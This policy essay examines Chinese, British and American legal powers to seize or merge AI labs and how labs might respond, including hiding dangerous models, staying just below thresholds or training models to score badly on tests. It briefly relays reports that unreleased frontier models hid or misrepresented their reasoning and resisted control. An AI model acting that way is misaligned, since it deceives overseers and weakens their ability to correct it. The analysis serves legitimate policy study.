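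## Powers over AI labs in China and the United Kingdom

China's government already has much broader powers over its companies than an American president has, and the British Parliament could give ministers such powers in a day. But China has shown little sign of merging its labs, and Britain's leading lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

### China's mobilization law

China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) gives the official definition of defense mobilization, which covers measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". The revision also added a clause on advanced technology and emerging fields.

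Under the April draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilization when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and urgent, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. The adopted law has two more articles, so some details may have changed. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that the adopted wording probably lets Beijing use the law short of war.

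Once mobilization begins, companies that supply technology, data or software for military research must serve that research first, much as they would under an American priority order. The draft goes further than the Defense Production Act by also requiring government departments to arrange for other organizations to lend technology and staff to whoever has the military task. If Beijing gave DeepSeek such a task, it could use this clause to make Moonshot, a rival lab, share its training methods and send engineers. That would come close to consolidation, although both companies would keep their owners.

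Most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 would also owe "national defense service", though the age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. The service includes supporting the armed forces, dealing with war damage and helping to keep order. To require AI work under this duty, officials would have to treat building models as support for the armed forces, which seems easy to justify for a model that can hack.

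The government can also requisition property. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the military submits a request, government offices coordinate and issue orders to the owners, and the authorities pay for damage and other direct losses. The draft's definition of civilian resources includes facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which clearly covers data centers but less obviously covers model weights. The government must return requisitioned property after use, so this power alone would not support a permanent merger.

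The adopted law adds expropriation, which can be permanent. Domino Theory presents this as a new power, but China Daily's text of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already allowed both requisition and expropriation for mobilization. The 2020 text promises "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. If a lab had spent 20 billion yuan on equipment and investors valued it at 300 billion, the government could argue that it owed close to 20 billion, because most of the valuation reflects profits the lab had not yet earned.

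Analysts disagree about how much the revision changes for AI companies. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) claims that it leaves no meaningful legal barrier between a company's data and the military, but the draft only tells the state to set up a data service for mobilization, and Datenna sells tools for screening Chinese companies. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues more carefully that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset". However, The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs had been deeply involved in military work, so Beijing may have a strong legal claim on the labs that it has not used much.

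### Intelligence law, party committees and state shareholders

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies without any mobilization. It requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. An intelligence agency could plausibly use it to demand a copy of a lab's weights or early access to a new model. The law would not let the agency appoint the lab's directors or merge the lab with a competitor.

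China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. Under the party's constitution, a workplace with three or more party members should have one. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, its formal role is weaker and consists mainly of promoting party policy and supervising compliance with the law. A committee at a private lab could tell officials what the lab was building and pass their wishes back to the lab, but it would have no formal vote on a merger.

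A special management share gives the state a more direct say in a company's decisions. Typically, a state-backed investor buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary and receives far more rights than a stake that size would normally carry. In 2021, such an investor took 1 percent of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Officials have used these shares mostly at companies that publish news and videos, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has issued any.

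The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round. But they may not have gained much control over the company. In an earlier round of more than 50 billion yuan, investors had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). If the October round worked the same way, the state-backed investors could own a large share of DeepSeek and still have few votes.

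### What Beijing did to its labs in 2026

Beijing's measures in 2026 were mainly meant to keep people and technology in the country. From early in the year, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that officials extended this requirement in September to the spouses and children of some executives. New exit rules had taken effect on September 15, allowing the government to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. In *怕都跑去美國？*, 黃 (2026) noted that the curbs on AI specialists were not a total ban, and that it was unclear whether they covered every restricted person's family.

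Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, but left the company in private hands. Manus was raising $500 million by October, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed new export controls. The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 relate to AI, including large language models and computing clusters. Within a week, the AI labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, because the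 draft applies to transferring the technology itself.

In September, China's internet regulator was also checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests on to Claude. This check, one of the few measures aimed at named labs, concerned where data went. None of these steps depended on how dangerous a model was, although the draft export rules come close, because they would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

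### Whether Beijing needs a trigger

An essay in the Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize labs, because it can steer them through licensing, government purchases, data rules and access to compute. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and weaken the competition that made the labs useful. Even in a crisis, the essay predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and partnerships with state companies, and would take ownership only if those measures failed.

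Beijing doesn't need a formal trigger for most of these steps. If party leaders decided that a model was too dangerous, they could tell the lab to stop, and a court would be unlikely to overrule them. This is much faster than the American process, but it leaves the judgment to a few leaders, who may hear bad news late if their subordinates are afraid to report it. If Beijing published a threshold, labs and local officials would at least know what to report.

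A formal law is more useful when many organizations have to act together. Domino Theory observes that Beijing often passes national laws to standardize what local officials already do. Moving staff and computing power from several private labs into one project would involve provincial governments, cloud companies and investors. A mobilization order would give them all the same instructions. The order would also require a declared threat, which could alarm Washington.

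The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if, among other conditions, there is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with different priorities. The phrase "development interests" in the mobilization law would fit that situation better than an accident at a Chinese lab. An American model could therefore trigger the Chinese measures, and an American merger might too.

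There is little public evidence that Beijing plans to merge its AI labs. It has merged large companies before, notably its two main train makers in 2015, but it owned both. The number of competitors in AI has been growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three new entrants from elsewhere in the tech industry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build their own models. Lin (2026) calls the competition brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, and Yu (2026) describes the system as "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI*.

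The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that China would begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and that its best researchers would gradually join a collective led by one company. No sign of this was visible by December 2026. That is only moderate evidence against the prediction, because Beijing would probably keep an early plan secret. The travel controls would be a sensible first step toward a merger, since a national project would need the researchers to stay, but they would make just as much sense if Beijing only wanted to stop American companies from hiring them.

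### British emergency powers

In Britain, Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary laws in an emergency. An emergency includes a war, terrorism, or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or disruption of energy supplies. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The temporary laws must also be needed urgently, and ministers must have reason to doubt that existing laws would work well or quickly enough.

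These emergency regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. Section 22 allows the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". If a model had escaped and was shutting down hospitals, ministers could order officials to take over servers in Britain that day. Ministers would have a much weaker case if a model had only passed a hacking test, because they would have to show that an emergency was about to occur.

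Parliament and the courts limit these powers. The regulations lapse seven days after Parliament receives them unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, each rule must be appropriate, proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. The regulations cannot conscript anyone into military service or ban strikes, so DeepMind's researchers could still take industrial action. The government did not use Part 2 of the Act even to respond to Covid.

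To take lasting control of a lab, ministers would ask Parliament for a new law, which can pass very quickly. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers direct Chinese-owned British Steel to keep its furnaces running. Britain also has no written constitution that guarantees owners compensation at full market value. When the government nationalized the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and the shareholders received nothing. The courts upheld this. Parliament could also tell a valuer to assume that nobody may sell a model above the danger threshold, though the owners of a profitable lab would have a stronger human rights claim than the owners of a failed bank.

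### The National Security and Investment Act and DeepMind

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers review a deal that gives someone control of a company or asset. If the deal threatens national security, they can block it, attach conditions or undo it. In 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a Welsh factory it had already bought. The act also covers software and trade secrets, so ministers could review an agreement that let another company use DeepMind's model weights.

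Only an acquisition can start such a review, so a dangerous new model would not be enough. Ministers also cannot use the act to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the act reaches back only to November 12, 2020. But if the US government made Google transfer DeepMind to a national project, the British company would get a new controller, and British ministers could try to use the act to block that part of the deal or impose conditions on it.

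Britain's government has some of the world's best AI testers, but it could seize only part of DeepMind. Emergency regulations could cover the London offices, the British company's property, and any servers in the country, including those at Google's data center in Waltham Cross, north of London. But Google trains its largest models across several data centers, and most of its data centers are abroad. Google could also cut off its London staff's access to its systems, perhaps before officials arrived.

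British ministers could order DeepMind's managers in London to hand over weights while they still had access. Google would resist, and the US government could forbid the transfer. Britain had a similar but smaller dispute in 2025, when it ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers, and American officials pressed Britain to back down. DeepMind would matter far more to the US government than a backup service. In practice, Britain could mainly disrupt DeepMind's research by closing the London offices, because it could not continue that research without Google.

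### Compute, weights and staff abroad

Any government whose labs use machines in other countries would face the same problem. Chinese companies have trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Beijing could order such a company to hand over its account, but the data center's owner could close the account. The Cairo Review lists loss of control over compute, for instance through offshore clusters, among the conditions that might push Beijing toward harsher measures. The United States has more influence over foreign data centers because many depend on American chips and companies. Still, an American takeover of a lab with machines in Abu Dhabi would need the United Arab Emirates to cooperate, or at least not to object.

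Copied weights are harder to recover than machines. Suppose a lab's weights exist in 20 places and officials have a 95 percent chance of finding and securing each copy. The chance that they secure all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. One copy is enough if the government only wants to use the model, but a single missed copy may defeat a takeover meant to stop others from using it.

Once a company has published a model's weights, recovering every copy is unrealistic. Anyone could already download the weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, when Beijing was proposing controls on AI hacking tools, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Beijing could forbid Z.ai to release its next model, but foreign users would still have GLM-5.3. An American merger would have even less effect on Chinese weights. If open Chinese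 models were only a few months behind the American threshold, merging the American labs would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by about that long.

Researchers can leave, and their home governments may have claims on them. A merged American project would have to decide whether to give clearances to the labs' many Chinese researchers, and if it refused, some might take their knowledge to a lab in China. The draft mobilization law imposes its service duty on Chinese citizens and has no exemption for those living abroad. Beijing could not easily enforce that duty in California, but it could put pressure on their relatives in China. If Britain took over DeepMind's London office, the foreign researchers there would have a simpler choice, since Google could offer them the same work in another country.

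## How labs act when they expect a takeover

Google could move DeepMind's work out of London after a British seizure, but if consolidation came late, a lab that expected a takeover could start preparing years before it happened. No government has committed to merging AI labs in this way, so there is little direct evidence of how they would prepare. But economists have measured how oil companies responded to the risk of nationalization, which they have faced for decades, and how banks responded to rules that start at a fixed size.

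### Ways to prepare

A lab that expects to lose its data centers has less reason to build them. If it faces a 10 percent chance of seizure each year, it has only a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of still owning a new data center after five years. It will prefer spending that pays off sooner, such as spending to sell more access to its existing models, unless it trusts the government to pay a fair price.

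Competition to survive the merger, however, gives labs a reason to speed up. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab gets its rivals' compute. Suppose three evenly matched labs expect a merger in which the lab that absorbs the others gets 150 and each of the others gets 50. With equal chances, each lab expects about 83. If one lab gives up 10 to go faster and raises its chance of winning to one half, it expects 90. But if all three do this, their chances are equal again and each expects only 73. The 10 could represent spending on extra chips or the risks of skipping safety tests. If the losing labs received 100 instead of 50, giving up 10 to go faster would no longer be worthwhile.

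A lab might also stop just short of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the lab could end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 and work on better algorithms instead. It could also cross the threshold and keep the model for its own researchers. It would give up sales of that model, but the model could still speed up its research, and most outsiders would judge the lab by its weaker public products.

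Moving abroad would take longer. Redwood Research argues that the president could block a lab's move out of the country, so the lab would have to start well before the threshold. Its first steps would be hard to tell from ordinary expansion, since AI companies also build data centers abroad to get electricity and be near customers.

Finally, a lab can try to become the government's favorite. In his essay on nationalizing a lab, jhallard imagines several labs competing to be the easiest for the government to work with. Officials would find it hard to see which lab was improving fastest but easy to see which had completed compliance checklists and was willing to agree to terms, so labs would have a reason to work on compliance and cooperation instead of improving faster. He also thinks officials might pick a lab that is cooperative but behind and try to raise it to the frontier with chips and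 contracts. If labs expected that, they would have less incentive to race, because being agreeable would be more useful than being ahead.

### Why a lab might hide a dangerous model

A lab usually knows before anyone else that its model has crossed a threshold. An example with invented numbers shows when the lab would do better to keep that quiet.

Suppose a lab is worth 100 to its owners if the government leaves it alone. If the lab discloses a dangerous model, there is a 60 percent chance that the government takes over the lab and pays the owners half its value. The expected value of disclosure is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Hiding the model costs 10, perhaps in lost sales and extra secrecy. There is a 20 percent chance that officials find out, which leaves the owners with 20 before the cost of hiding. The expected value of hiding the model is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74, which is more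 than 70, so the lab hides it.

If the government pays a share *c* of the lab's value, disclosure is worth 40 + 60*c*. That exceeds 74 when *c* is above 34/60, or about 57 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding | Better for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 74 | Hiding |
| Compensation rises to 60 percent | 76 | 74 | Disclosing |
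| Chance of discovery rises to 30 percent | 70 | 66 | Disclosing |
| A lab caught hiding keeps nothing | 70 | 70 | Neither |
| Chance of takeover after disclosure rises to 90 percent | 55 | 74 | Hiding |

The last row shows a problem for late consolidation. The more reliably the government acts on a warning, the more a lab loses by giving one. With a 90 percent chance of takeover, compensation would have to exceed 71 percent to make disclosure worthwhile.

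A lab's leaders also care about things other than money. If they value their independence at 15 and lose it in any takeover, including one that follows discovery, the necessary compensation in the original example rises from 57 to 67 percent. But leaders who fear their own model might report it even at a loss.

There is evidence that companies hide information from governments that might seize their property. Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, studied 72 industries in 51 countries over 16 years. They reasoned that a government is more tempted to seize profits from a high oil price than profits from good management. They used companies' accounts, share prices and trading to measure how opaque the companies were. In countries that protected property poorly, companies in industries that gain from expensive oil were more opaque when the oil price was high. The comparison controls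 for lasting differences between countries and industries, but the measure of opacity is indirect and could partly reflect something other than deliberate hiding.

The main example is Yukos, a Russian oil company that adopted unusually transparent accounting. Its market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The state then seized it and imprisoned its main owner, although his political ambitions probably mattered too. Other Russian oil companies learned from this, and a critic of the owner said the threat of nationalization was making them "go backward" in how they ran themselves.

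Openness also helped Yukos raise money, and Durnev and Guriev account for this in their theory. They predict that companies needing more outside capital will hide less, even where the government is grasping. Frontier labs need enormous amounts of capital, so they have a strong reason to tell investors how good their models are, and officials can read the same information. But a lab can advertise a model's skill at writing software without mentioning how well it breaks into networks.

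### Oil companies under threat

In 1975, the economist Ngo Van Long modeled how possible nationalization affects a mine or oil field. *Oil at risk* (Merrill and Orlando, 2020) gives a simple version of the argument. An owner can pump a barrel today and invest the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If investments earn 5 percent a year, waiting makes sense only if the owner expects the oil price to rise by at least 5 percent a year. If the owner also has a 10 percent chance each year of losing the oil, the price has to rise by about 15 percent a year. Few owners would expect that, so they pump sooner, which leaves less oil for later.

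Merrill and Orlando tested this on state oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa, which cannot easily move their business elsewhere. They compared monthly production with reported political violence from 1996 to 2014. Production rose after attacks, with the effect visible 6 to 15 months later. The effect came particularly from attacks on the police and the government, which protect property. These companies belonged to states threatened by rebels, so the result is evidence about fear of losing oil in general, and only indirectly about fear of nationalization.

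An earlier study, Bohn and Deacon's *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (1997), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It measured how secure ownership was in different countries using an index of political features that predicted economy-wide investment, such as the type of government and the frequency of coups and purges. Where ownership was one standard deviation more secure, companies drilled 46 percent more wells and produced 25 percent more oil. The explanation is that wells and pipelines are expensive, so owners who fear losing them build fewer.

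When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, this link was no longer statistically significant, partly because the index changes little within a country. Some other difference between safe and risky countries could therefore explain part of the link. In separate estimates for 25 countries, greater risk went with slower production in four and faster production in three (Iran, Iraq and Oman). Both studies may be right, since an owner can pump existing wells faster while drilling fewer new ones.

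That is roughly what happened in Venezuela, which nationalized its oil in 1975 after years of warning. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, collected about 50 years of data on the industry. In 1958 the government raised its share of oil profits from 50 to 65 percent and announced it would grant no more concessions. Over the next three years, investment in the industry fell by more than 70 percent, while oil investment elsewhere stayed stable. Production kept rising until 1970, but from the early 1960s the companies pumped more oil than they found. Shell, the country's second-largest producer, began shifting its operations elsewhere.

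The companies' foreign experts left as well. Foreigners held the most important technical and managerial posts, and more than 70 percent of them had university degrees. Their share of the workforce fell from 12 percent in 1957 to about 2 percent by the takeover. The state inherited an industry that had lost much of its expertise, and ten years later production was 45 percent of its 1970 level.

Çakır Melek used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened without the warning. A sudden takeover would have caused larger losses at first, because activity would have dropped all at once, but smaller losses in the long run. The model fits well, reproducing about 80 percent of the change in productivity between 1961 and 1980, but it covers only one country. Higher taxes might also have driven away some investment even if nobody had expected a takeover.

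Training a frontier model is like drilling an oil well, because the company spends the money long before it earns any. A credible threat of seizure with poor compensation would therefore probably slow the labs down. This would delay reaching the dangerous capability threshold, which some supporters of consolidation might welcome, but it would also help Chinese labs catch up. An oil company that expects seizure also has a motive to pump faster from its existing wells. That motive is weaker for AI labs, because selling access to a model does not use it up. A lab might still hurry to release a model, or even publish its weights, before it lost the right to.

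The loss of experts is the most worrying part of the comparison. AI researchers could leave just as easily, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In a thought experiment, jhallard expects the damage to begin quietly. Employees of a lab under pressure would work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. A few senior researchers would leave, and managers would spend their time reorganizing teams. He admits that many of these details will turn out to be wrong.

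### Banks just below the limit

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which set stricter rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and even stricter rules for those with more than $50 billion. Banks above $10 billion, for example, had to run yearly stress tests and accept a cap on their debit card fees.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found an unusual number of banks just below both limits. This was not simply a preference for round numbers, because there was no such cluster at $20 billion or $40 billion, or at the two limits before the act. The paper used banks' efforts to stay small to estimate that crossing the first limit cost a bank about 0.41 percent of its yearly profits, and crossing the second cost another 0.11 percent. These estimates were much lower than the banks' own.

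So a bank that would otherwise have grown to about $11 billion kept itself below $10 billion to save less than half a percent of its profits. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the limits expanded their assets and loans more slowly. Staying small can also hurt customers. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compared banks near a $250 million limit with other banks, before and after regulators introduced the limit in 1995. Banks near the limit slowed their growth and turned down more loan applications in poorer areas, and other banks did not make up the difference.

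A takeover is much worse for a company than a stress test. In the disclosure example, crossing the threshold openly cuts the lab's expected value by 30 percent. The formula that Alvero and colleagues used for banks implies that, facing a loss that large, even a firm that would naturally grow to three times the limit would stay below it. The formula assumes a particular relation between size and profit, so it gives only a rough estimate for labs, but it suggests that a takeover threshold could hold back all frontier labs, including those that would otherwise have gone far past it.

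Whether staying below a threshold is bad depends on what the threshold measures. The banks really did stay smaller. If labs kept their models less dangerous to avoid a takeover, the threshold would have achieved much of its purpose without any merger. But a lab could stay below a compute threshold while its models became more dangerous, by getting more ability out of the same compute. If the threshold were based on a test, the lab could train a model to do badly on it. A lab could do either much more easily than a bank could disguise a billion dollars of assets.

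### What the AI labs did in 2026

By late 2026, the leading labs were withholding some of their strongest models from release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

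A lab that feared a takeover might behave in the same way, but safety concerns explain this case better. The employees said they worried that nobody knew how to control the models, and some feared that executives would release them anyway for profit. Anthropic also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Part of the gap also has an ordinary commercial explanation, since a lab always has a newer model in testing than on sale, and the difference will be large when progress is fast.

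The labs also advertised what their unreleased models could do. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, found with an unreleased version of Claude. In June, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned publicly that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. OpenAI publicized its own Critical rating for Astra. Companies trying to avoid a takeover by hiding their abilities would be unlikely to make these announcements.

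However, their openness is weak evidence of how they would behave under a takeover law. In 2026, a lab that disclosed a dangerous model faced voluntary testing and perhaps a short delay. In the example's terms, the chance of takeover was close to zero, so disclosure was worth almost the full 100. The same executives might be much less open if a bad test result could lead to the government taking over their company.

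Anthropic's securities filings also do not show whether the company expects a government takeover. Basu relayed a Reuters report that the company's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law penalizes companies that leave out important risks, so lawyers have good reason to include such a warning whatever the managers expect. The warning is also about the technology, and a lab could believe it fully while thinking a takeover very unlikely.

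Investors' behavior is more informative. If they had expected a seizure with poor compensation, they would have been reluctant to invest, as jhallard predicted they would be after a public fight with the government. Three months after the Pentagon's threat, Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $47 billion, and in its September prospectus the company was still seeking a valuation in the trillions. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. This is only a partial test of the prediction, because the threat to Anthropic was about contract terms, but it suggests that investors did not consider an uncompensated takeover likely.

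OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That reason is plausible after the summer's security failures. A lab that feared a takeover might also stay private, because private companies avoid many disclosure duties, but nothing in the public record suggests that this was OpenAI's motive.

Executives talked about nationalization, but most seem not to have expected it. By June, Palantir's Alex Karp had been warning other technology leaders about it for six months, and he complained that too many were "chill" about the danger. His advice not to boast about replacing workers shows in a small way how expected state action could change what companies say, although he was talking about jobs and Palantir is not a frontier lab. OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government fits the idea of courting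 officials better than any other event of 2026, but a company with so much business before the government has many other reasons to please it.

Ordinary competition can explain the labs' racing and heavy spending. They were competing for customers, researchers and prestige long before anyone proposed merging them, so expecting a takeover so far explains at most a little of what they do.

### Paying labs to tell the truth

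In the example, a promise to pay more than 57 percent of the lab's value makes disclosure the better choice, but only if the lab believes it. Governments often break such promises. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* examines 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries and concludes that when companies cannot tell how much a seizure would hurt the government, even the best possible contract will sometimes end in seizure. If a lab thought it had an 80 percent chance of receiving a promised 70 percent of its value, and otherwise expected 20 percent, the promise would be worth 60 percent to it, just above the 57 percent threshold. A lab would find the promise more convincing if Congress had already set aside the money than if the promise were only a clause in a law.

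Generous compensation can also encourage labs to build dangerous models by insuring them against a takeover. Suppose a lab can spend 10 on a model that will earn 15 if the government leaves it alone. With a 60 percent chance of an unpaid takeover, the lab expects to earn only 6, less than it would spend, so it does not build the model. If the government promises to pay the full 15 in a takeover, the lab is certain to make a profit of 5.

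Congress could avoid this by paying for everything except the dangerous model. If the lab is worth 100 and the model accounts for 20 of that, the owners would receive 80 in a takeover, well above the 57 they need to prefer disclosure. Courts would have to separate the model's value from that of the rest of the lab, which would be difficult when investors had bought shares because they expected such models. Congress could also reduce racing by paying all the labs on the same terms, regardless of which one ran the merged project.

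### Making concealment harder

A duty to disclose removes the lab's excuse for silence, but fines would have to be huge to change its decision. For a lab worth $1 trillion, the 30 percent expected loss in the example is $300 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $10 million a day would come to at most $3.65 billion over a year for a single violation, and the lab would pay only if it were caught. In the example, even taking everything from a lab that is caught would only make hiding and disclosing equally good for it. Prison sentences might do more, because executives would bear them personally, while shareholders bear the fines.

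Raising the chance of discovery works better. In the example, a chance above 25 percent makes disclosure worthwhile without an increase in compensation. Regular reports from every lab would help, because a lab could then hide a result only by falsifying its records. Sending the reports to testers who could not order a takeover would also help, though the labs would know that the results might reach someone who could.

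Employees are probably the best source of information. If each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, someone is almost certain to report it when 200 people know. The chance falls to 54 percent when 15 people know and 23 percent when five do. Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers would raise these figures. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, which suggests that labs already find it hard to keep such secrets.

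A lab could respond by telling fewer people, which would also leave fewer people to notice problems with the model. Automation will make this easier. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. He thinks the government could control the second much more easily, because officials know how to put pressure on executives and resignations would no longer do much harm. But the second lab would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. Waiting may therefore make a takeover easier for the government but also make it harder for officials to learn that one is due.

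### Published, vague and stepped thresholds

Companies can stop just short of a published threshold, as the banks did. A vague threshold avoids this but makes every lab that might be near it fear a takeover. In Bohn and Deacon's oil data, general insecurity of ownership was associated with far less drilling, while the bank rules mostly affected banks close to a limit. A vague threshold also lets officials use the threat of a takeover for other purposes, such as winning a contract dispute.

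Çakır Melek found that a sudden takeover would have cost Venezuela less in the long run. But a government that needs a new law to merge the labs can hardly surprise them, and one that kept its intentions secret could not promise compensation in advance. A reasonable compromise is to announce what kind of ability would trigger a takeover, such as breaking into hardened networks unaided, but keep the test itself secret and change it often.

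Congress could also replace one large threshold with several small ones. American bank regulators did something similar in 2019 when they replaced the single $50 billion category with four categories and phased in the rules. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that banks clustered less just below $50 billion afterward. Banks began to cluster below the new limits of $100 billion and $250 billion instead, but several grew past them.

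For AI labs, the early steps could be outside testing, then resident inspectors, then a government veto over new training runs. A lab would lose little by reporting that it had reached one of these steps, and each step would help officials see when the lab was nearing the next. A takeover would still be the last step, and the lab would lose far more from it than from any of the others. Inspectors would need to be in place well before then, while the lab still had little reason to keep them out.
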